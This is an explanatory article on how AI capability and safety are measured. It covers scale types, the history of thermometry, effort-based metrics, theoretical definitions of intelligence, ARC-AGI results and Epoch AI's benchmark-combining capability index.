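# Measuring AI capability and safety: by what systems do, or by the effort it takes to get there

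## What does it mean to measure how capable or how safe an AI system is?

Measuring an AI system means giving it a number by a fixed rule, so that people can compare it with other systems or with its own earlier versions. Developers, governments and researchers mostly want to measure a system's capability level, which is how much it can do, and its safety level, which is how well its developers and users prevent harm from it. These measurements usually start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 mathematics problems with one point for each right answer.

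Two well-known summaries of AI progress show different patterns of growth. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that combines scores from about 50 benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports a linear increase in capability, with equal gains in equal periods. The evaluation group METR instead estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons have grown exponentially, doubling repeatedly.

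*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that these graphs are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. METR's tasks are a kind of benchmark, and a model's time horizon closely follows the simple percentage of those tasks it completes, doubling with about every six percentage points. Plotting the score or the logarithm of the horizon gives something close to a straight line, while plotting the horizon in minutes gives an exponential curve from the same results. The logarithm of the horizon also tracks Epoch's index fairly well. More testing would therefore not settle which graph is right, because the disagreement is over the scale.

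### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The usual classification of scales came out of a dispute over whether anyone can measure human sensation. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of 19 to decide the question. The members debated for seven years and ended about as divided as they had begun. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that they were disagreeing about the meaning of the word "measurement". He proposed a practical test for sorting scales, based on how far one can change all the numbers on a scale, by a single rule, and still have it serve its purpose.

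On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. The hardness scale for minerals is the classic example, and any other numbers that kept the minerals in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. The only conversions that preserve such a scale multiply all the values by a constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Its zero is a convention, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*). A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as long" is meaningful, and the only conversions that preserve it multiply all the values by a constant, as in converting inches to centimetres.

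Whether a scale is only ordinal matters when someone makes claims about the speed of progress. Suppose the best AI model scores 10 in one year, 12 in the next and 14 in the year after. Progress looks steady. But if the scale is only ordinal, an analyst could just as well square the scores or take their logarithms, because both preserve the ranking of the models. Squaring gives 100, 144 and 196, so progress appears to accelerate, while taking logarithms makes it appear to slow down.

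| Everyday claim | Scale it needs |
|---|---|
| "Model A is more capable than model B" | Ordinal |
| "AI improved faster this year than last year" | Interval |
| "Progress is accelerating" | Interval |
| "This model is twice as capable" | Ratio |
| "Capability doubles every few months" | Ratio |
| "Safety is falling behind capability" | Ratio for both, plus a common unit if the claim is about amounts |

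The claim that safety is falling behind capability is the most demanding because it involves two scales. If capability and safety are measured in different units, changing the size of either unit can change which number is larger, so it is meaningless to say that one level is behind the other. Percentage growth rates stay the same when the unit changes, provided each scale has a true zero.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how much a finding can depend on the choice of scale. It tested four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the index and the time horizon. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem in text before answering) and other models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Using the index alone, Epoch AI had estimated gains of about 8 points a year before April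 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The analysts took the logarithm of the time horizon before testing it, so doubling at a constant rate counted as steady progress and only doubling that sped up counted as acceleration. If they had left the horizon in minutes, doubling at a constant rate would also have counted as acceleration.

A sudden bend is stronger evidence than a gradual curve, because smoothly rescaling the axis can't create or remove one. The bend could still come from the tests, and Lewis suspects it does, because many new benchmarks suited to reasoning models appeared around the same time.

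A measure can be on a ratio scale without being a ratio scale of the thing people care about. Six correct answers out of ten is 50% more than four, but a pupil who gets six in mathematics is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four. Lewis describes two steps, from the reading to the quantity that the test measures, and from that quantity to the ability of interest. Even loose links between these preserve order, so the pupil with six is probably the better mathematician. To tell how much better, both links must be close to lawlike. They are in sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. They are not in football, where the great players do not run ten times as fast as ordinary professionals, and nobody has a scale for how much better they are.

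### How temperature got its scale

Physicists once faced the same problem with temperature, and they solved it. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and it is the best available model of what finding a proper scale involves.

Even establishing a thermometer's fixed points took work. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, drawing on Chang's book, that when the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments' readings for the boiling point of water differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, then heated it to 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. Experimenters eventually found that steam at standard atmospheric pressure gave a more reliable fixed point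 than boiling water.

Thermometers that match at two temperatures can still differ in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, gives the readings of three thermometers that all show 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, one would already need to know the true temperature, which is what the thermometers were meant to measure.

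De Luc tried to avoid the circularity by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the mixture's temperature should be. When the calculated temperature was 40, on a scale running to 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6 and the alcohol thermometer read 33.7, so mercury seemed the best choice. But the calculation assumed that each additional degree takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton and others with different theories of heat rejected.

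In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault required only that thermometers of one type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer showed 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 360.5 °C and another, made of a different glass, read 354 °C. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. Regnault had found the most consistent instrument, but its consistency did not prove that equal steps on its scale were equal steps of temperature.

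In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called the air thermometer's scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He considered it good enough for practice, but it depended on one substance. Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the work a perfect engine yields from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies it runs between, not on what the engine contains. Thomson therefore defined the degree so that a unit of heat passing down through one degree would yield the same work anywhere on the scale. By this standard the air thermometer's degrees were unequal, because a unit of heat yielded less work per degree at high temperatures than at low ones.

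This was still not the modern Kelvin scale. *A History of Thermodynamics* gives the relation between the two, which one can write as

T = 273 × (373/273)^(θ/100)

where θ is the temperature on Thomson's 1848 scale and T the modern one. The 1848 scale is a logarithm of the Kelvin scale. Every doubling of T adds about 222 degrees to θ, and θ has no bottom, since the complete absence of heat lies at minus infinity. So physicists had two scales, both independent of any substance, and steady growth on one was exponential growth on the other, just as with the time horizon and its logarithm.

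They had reasons to choose one over another. In 1854 Thomson redefined temperature so that the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat a perfect engine takes in to the heat it gives out, which yields a ratio scale. The same T appears in the simple law relating the pressure and volume of a gas. Rudolf Clausius also found that dividing heat by T gives the change in entropy, a property of a body's state. There is more reason to use a scale that appears in several independent laws than one that is merely convenient.

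Thomson and James Joule then connected the definition to real instruments by measuring how far actual gases depart from the ideal. According to NYU's notes, the corrections to the air thermometer came to less than half a degree between 0 and 300 °C. The corrections were circular because they relied on measurements made with uncorrected thermometers. Later physicists handled this by using the corrected values to calculate new corrections.

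A natural metric is a scale whose units come from the thing measured and not from convention. Counting eggs is the purest case, because the unit is one egg. The Kelvin scale comes close. People chose the size of the kelvin, but the behaviour of heat determines where zero lies and which temperature is double another. AI capability has no scale of this kind. Epoch's index first put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150, only because Epoch changed how it set the scale. That change is as harmless as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A more serious problem is that the equal steps on the index depend on an assumption about how scores rise with ability, much as those on a mercury thermometer depend on an assumption about how mercury expands.

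Lewis doubts that AI measurement will soon repeat the success of thermometry. The liquids used in thermometers mostly gave slightly distorted versions of one another's readings, whereas measures of AI produce curves with different shapes. AI also has few outside reference points comparable to freezing and boiling. AI researchers have one advantage over psychologists who test people, because AI systems do not tire and can be reset and retested.

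### Output, effort and three meanings of "work"

Benchmark scores, time horizons and failure rates are all output metrics, which measure what a system does in testing or in use. The alternative is an effort-based metric, which expresses a level of capability or safety as the work needed to reach it. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) proposes this for both capability and safety, whether or not natural metrics for them exist. The work may be measured in dollars, months of research time or computing. The unit for computing is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication, and a training run's total FLOP is its training compute.

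Effort has a true zero, so one amount can be twice another, and safety work and capability work can be measured in the same unit. We can therefore calculate a safety tax, which is the work needed for safety as a share of the work spent on capability. If a system needs $1 billion of safety work for $10 billion of capability work, its safety tax is 10%.

Ratios on a scale of effort compare amounts of work, so a system that took twice the work is not necessarily twice as capable. Any claim about what a system can do still requires testing it. Better methods also reach the same results with less work, so a level stated in dollars or FLOP needs a date or a reference method. A team that wastes its budget does not move up the scale, because Cotton-Barratt defines a level by what one would expect a given amount of work to achieve.

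"Effort" has two other meanings in this field, and the three are easy to confuse because all can be measured in hours. For example, a developer might spend a million hours of staff time building a model. In tests, the model might complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. An outside expert might need 40 hours to get past its safeguards and extract instructions it should refuse to give.

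The million hours are the work of building the system, and only these belong on an effort-based scale in Cotton-Barratt's sense. The five hours are the time a human would need for the task. They are not part of the work of making the model, and the model itself may finish in minutes, so a time horizon is an output metric even though it is measured in hours. The 40 hours are the work an attacker needs to defeat the protections. They also come from testing the finished system, and they describe all or part of its safety level.

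An increase in hours means something different in each case. Needing more hours to build the same system is bad for its developer, a longer human task time means a more capable model, and a longer attack means better protection. Dividing the attacker's 40 hours by the five-hour task gives eight, which is not a safety tax or any other useful measure. The human and attacker figures also depend on who does the work. A more experienced engineer would finish the five-hour task sooner, and an attacker with better tools might need ten hours instead of 40 against the same system.

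## Does theory supply a natural unit of intelligence?

Physicists gave temperature a natural scale by tying it to a law that holds for every perfect engine, whatever the engine contains. Several researchers have tried to do something similar for intelligence, defining it from first principles instead of from a chosen set of test questions. The best-known attempts are universal intelligence, which averages an agent's success over all possible environments; optimisation power, which measures how unlikely an agent's achievements are; and skill-acquisition efficiency, which compares what a system learns with what it needed in order to learn it.

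### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds with observations and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. Chess fits this description, and so does a maze. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

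Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. The terms mean the following:

- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
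- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

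The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in almost all the others. A crude learner that records which actions have brought rewards scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, weights each one as the formula does, and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

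Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. Adding a few hundred bits would turn it into a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The new program would be under 11,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. We can still find upper limits on K by running short programs to see what they print, but some programs run forever, and no general method can tell these from slow ones.

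Legg and Hutter saw this as a problem for testing, not for the definition. They suggested generating environments at random and averaging an agent's results. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build a practical test, a task they called "not straightforward".

### The choice of reference machine

A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in chess command can describe chess in a few bits, while a language without one needs thousands. The formula therefore requires a reference machine, a particular universal computer used to measure program lengths.

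The choice of reference machine hardly matters for many purposes, because any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. But universal intelligence uses K as an exponent in its weights, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new reference machine could change how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the machines were simple.

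Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be arbitrarily large. Suppose AIXI, built with one reference machine, moves left first. One can define an environment that gives no reward forever after that first move, and full reward forever after any other. One can then choose a second reference machine on which this environment's program is so short that it carries 99.9% of the total weight. Measured on that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.999, whatever it does afterwards. A related construction brings any computable agent, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

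Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude such machines and keep the rest. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine still involves choosing the standard machine.

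The intelligence scale depends on the choice of reference machine, much as early temperature scales depended on whether the thermometer used mercury or alcohol. No known theorem removes this dependence. Researchers could agree on a machine, but the scale would then be a convention. The choice can change how systems rank as well as the size of the units. Even "A is more intelligent than B", which needs only an ordinal scale, can be true with one machine and false with another.

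### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, proposed a measure that needs much less machinery. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he suggested listing the possible outcomes, ranking them by the agent's preferences, and counting how many are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The smaller that share of the total, the more powerful the agent. Taking a logarithm expresses the result in bits:

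optimisation power = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

Suppose a program has to choose a hospital's staff rota from 1,024 possibilities and picks the eighth best. Eight of the 1,024 rotas, or one in 128, are at least as good as its choice, so the program has exerted 7 bits of optimisation power. The best rota would score 10 bits and the worst would score 0. A random choice scores about 1.4 bits on average, so a single success may be luck.

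Bits have some of the properties of a natural unit. They have a true zero, and they add up, so 7 bits on each of two unrelated problems make 14. But the count depends on how one divides the outcomes. Suppose each of the best eight rotas comes in 16 versions that differ only in where the staff hold a weekly meeting. Counting the versions separately gives 128 top outcomes among 1,144, and the same choice is then worth only about 3.2 bits instead of 7.

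The count also depends on the ranking. A rota ranked eighth by management might be ranked 512th by the nurses, so it counts for 7 bits on one ranking and 1 bit on the other. Anyone free to choose the ranking can give any outcome the full 10 bits by putting it first.

Using probabilities instead of a plain count solves the problem of how to divide outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, assumes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. Splitting an outcome into versions then splits its probability, so the total stays the same. However, someone must choose the default, and the result depends on that choice. The program scores 7 bits for reaching the top eight if the default is a random rota, but 1 bit if the default is an experienced manager who would get there half the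 time.

Optimisation power also leaves out how much work the agent had to do. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post discussed checkers, which a program can play perfectly and mechanically from the opening position. Playing mechanically doesn't affect the program's score, which reflects only how improbable the result would be without the program. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power*, asked whether the unit should be bits per second, but pointed out that a faster clock would raise the figure, although speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold does not make it intelligent. In the forum thread *How to measure optimisation power*, a contributor answered a similar complaint by saying that resources such as computing time and memory already count implicitly, but this is true only if the ranking of outcomes takes them into account.

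### Skill for a given amount of learning

Legg and Hutter deliberately kept resources out of their definition. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argued, would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. François Chollet, an AI researcher, took the opposite view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying endless practice, so skill alone says little about intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

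intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the information it receives while practising. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond the practice. If two systems with the same priors become equally good at a game, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

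This definition includes effort, but in the form of the learner's own experience rather than the developers' work. Needing more experience to reach the same skill lowers the score, whereas more effort raises it on Cotton-Barratt's effort-based scale.

Chollet did not claim to have found a natural unit. His full formula also relies on program lengths and a fixed universal machine, so it has the same difficulties as universal intelligence. He rejected the search for one absolute scale and limited his measure to tasks that matter to people: "An anthropocentric frame of reference is not only legitimate, it is necessary."

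To make comparisons fair in practice, he proposed tests that assume only the knowledge people are thought to be born with. That knowledge covers objects that persist and move continuously, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The tests avoid language and learned symbols, even arrows.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's tests, known as ARC-AGI, apply this idea. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing it, measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game, and compares this with a human baseline.

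AI systems have improved quickly on these tests. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, the strongest models still scored below 1% in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The organisers plan a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that call for new ideas.

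ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, also plots scores against cost per task, because it considers solving problems with few resources part of intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold. Higher scores do not always cost more. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost less because it finished the games in fewer actions.

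But dollars are a poor substitute for the priors and experience in Chollet's formula. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that was about 57 times cheaper per task than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, and the advantage fell to about 11 times, although neither system had changed. The comparison also counts only the cost of answering the puzzles and leaves out BDH-CQ's training, which included ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and several related collections.

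Counting actions comes closer to measuring experience, but it covers only what happens during the game. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, yet it only tied with two rival models on other puzzles of the same genre. In one of those puzzles, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, which *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) takes as a sign of familiarity. The score also depends on developers' work. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, attributes a top-ranked entry's performance to many complementary design and training choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence.

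### Comparing two real systems

A hospital choosing between two AI systems could not look up their universal intelligence. It could borrow the general idea and test both in many environments, but it would have to choose the environments and their weights itself. The formula is more useful to theorists, who can use it to prove things about idealised agents.

Optimisation power can give the hospital a number. Suppose one system picks the eighth-best rota of 1,024 and the other picks the 64th-best. The first has exerted 7 bits, because a random choice would do at least as well one time in 128, and the second has exerted 4 bits, because a random choice would do at least as well one time in 16. But the hospital has to rank the rotas to calculate this, and the ranking already shows which system did better. The bits also don't show how the two compare at writing discharge letters.

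In the December 2026 results that Faisal reports, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. These scores are useful evidence for a buyer who often faces unfamiliar problems. They matter less for routine work, where skill from long training is as good as skill picked up on the spot. The scores alone don't show that Fable is the more efficient learner in Chollet's sense, because that also depends on how much each model had practised on similar games before the test.

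## Can benchmark scores be combined into one scale of capability?

Even if theory supplies no unit of capability, researchers can try to build a scale from existing benchmark results. A single benchmark covers too narrow a range of capability. The first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Most benchmarks also saturate within months or a few years, meaning that the best systems all score too high for the benchmark to separate them. Averaging scores across benchmarks does not solve the problem, because models have been tested on different benchmarks, and one tested only on easy ones would rank too high.

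### Item response theory

Exam boards face the same difficulty when pupils sit different papers. A common solution is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the two:

chance of a right answer = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

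The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0% and 100%. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below. Chess Elo ratings use the same formula, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty and a different unit.

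In this version, called the Rasch model, an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7 on every question. But some questions separate strong candidates from weak ones more sharply than others, so a two-parameter version gives each question a slope as well as a difficulty. On a question with a steep slope, a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success.

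The method can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark, model C scores 50% on a hard one, and model B takes both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0, A's capability is 1 and B's is 2. B's 27% means its capability is one unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, so that difficulty is 3. C's 50% means its capability equals that difficulty, so C is also at 3, two units above A.

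### The Rosetta Stone method

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applies this idea to AI models. It treats each benchmark as if it were a single question:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability at which a model scores 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope. It is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to hard.

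Ho and colleagues worked with whole benchmarks, so they could include many for which nobody has published results on individual questions. The drawback is that the result depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would count twice as much.

The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The researchers left out models with three or fewer scores, because those do little to link one benchmark to another. They searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. They did not use release dates or training compute, so the method does not force capability to rise over time.

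The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because the gaps between capabilities and difficulties stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test from 2019, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. Using a different benchmark as the reference made little difference.

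The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To check whether the result depended on a few benchmarks, the researchers refitted the statistical model 100 times, dropping some benchmarks at random each time. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

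The Epoch Capabilities Index is a regularly updated version of the paper's scale. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals about 24 points on the index, and the paper's yearly gain equals about 13 points. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a score. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can shift slightly even if its own results stay the same.

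In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now top the index, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Small differences between the top scores mean little. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of it, so the true order of the four models is uncertain.

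### One ability or several

A single number is informative only if models that are better at one kind of task tend to be better at others. The best evidence that they do is that the index can predict a measure outside it, METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the models with published horizons, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and used it to predict the horizons of the remaining models. The R² was 0.85, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

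Most individual benchmarks had lower correlations. The correlation was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models, and high correlations are easy to get from so few points. The method also predicts benchmark scores fairly well, with a typical error of about ten percentage points.

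Ho and colleagues add that the rankings match what users report, for example by placing GPT-5 above o3, an earlier OpenAI model. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison was informal and almost any scale that ranks newer models above older ones would pass it.

They also checked whether developers had inflated their models' scores by training for well-known benchmarks. Capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on those they do not. That difference is less than three months of progress, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced one as large.

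Some of the correlation between benchmarks arises because the data span several years in which models improved at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks tend to rise together. Similarly, a study of children aged 5 to 15 would find a strong correlation between height and vocabulary because both increase with age, even if taller ten-year-olds knew no more words than shorter ones.

Models from different developers depart from the general trend in different ways. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues also cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, who looked for the combination of scores on which models differ most, and then for the next most important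 combination. The first was close to general capability. He named the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. Together they accounted for most of the variation in scores.

Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model that leads overall can trail in one of these fields. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores differ by six points, which is about five months of progress at the recent pace.

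Which of these models is more capable in general therefore depends on how much weight mathematics and programming get, and nothing about the models determines those weights. A highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being excellent in its own field. A single number works well for comparing models released two years apart, but the separate indices are more useful for comparing close competitors.

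### Whether equal steps are equal

Even if one dimension is enough, the index may have only an ordinal scale. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis objects that the size of the steps comes from the logistic curve, which is a conventional choice rather than a finding about AI.

Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on the same benchmark. Under the logistic curve with a slope of 1, the lower gap is one unit and the upper gap is two. Statisticians also use the complementary log-log curve, 1 − e^(−e^x), which leaves 0% slowly and approaches 100% quickly. It makes the upper gap only about 1.4 times the lower one. Two more curves give two more answers:

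| Curve assumed | Gap from 27% to 50% | Gap from 50% to 88% | Upper gap ÷ lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.7 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| Mirror image of the complementary log-log | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |

The units differ from row to row, so only the last column is comparable.

Either of the lopsided curves could plausibly be the right one to use. Suppose a model solves a problem whenever at least one of its ideas works. If working ideas turn up at random, and each unit of capability multiplies their average number by the same factor, the model's scores will follow the complementary log-log curve. If instead the model fails whenever it makes a single mistake, and each unit of capability divides the average number of mistakes by the same factor, its scores will follow the mirror image. Working out how much better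 the 88% model is therefore requires knowing whether success on the tasks depends mainly on having a good idea or on avoiding errors.

Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis with a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, in place of the logistic curve. The two fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 for the straight line and 0.864 for the logistic, so the data do not settle which is correct.

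Lewis considers this part of the problem fairly minor, because changing the curve for all benchmarks at once leaves the overall pattern much the same. Replacing each model's score with its rank discards the size of the gaps between scores, but the results still correlate with the index at about 0.97.

He is more worried about the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, and we relabel them 1, 4 and 9. Each benchmark's curve can be redrawn to give the same score at 4 as it used to give at 2, and the same score at 9 as at 3. Every prediction stays the same, but two equal gaps have become gaps of 3 and 5. Only the requirement that all the curves be logistic rules out the second set of numbers. There is no obvious reason why benchmarks on subjects as different as geography and programming should share one shape, and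 in practice they fit the logistic curve to varying degrees.

This matters for claims about how fast AI is progressing. If progress slowed while designers built new benchmarks with tasks ever closer in difficulty, small gains in capability would produce large gains in score, and progress could look steady. The formula can correct for this by assigning the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but the correction is reliable only if the curve shape it assumes for all benchmarks is right.

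Education researchers face the same problem when they link tests for different school years into one scale. Depending on the method, children's learning appears to speed up or slow down as they get older. Those researchers may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of pupils, but the index has only about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

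### The apparent acceleration of 2024

The most important claim about speed comes from Ho and colleagues, who found that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. This 1.95-fold increase is just short of the doubling they had chosen as their threshold for detecting an acceleration. When they applied their procedure to simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible changes for further study.

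Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tested the claim more thoroughly. It covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record on the index. Two straight lines meeting in April 2024 fitted the records better than one line, even after a penalty for the extra complexity. The analysts then resampled the data 2,000 times, and two lines still fitted better in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the penalty. The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence. Its 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

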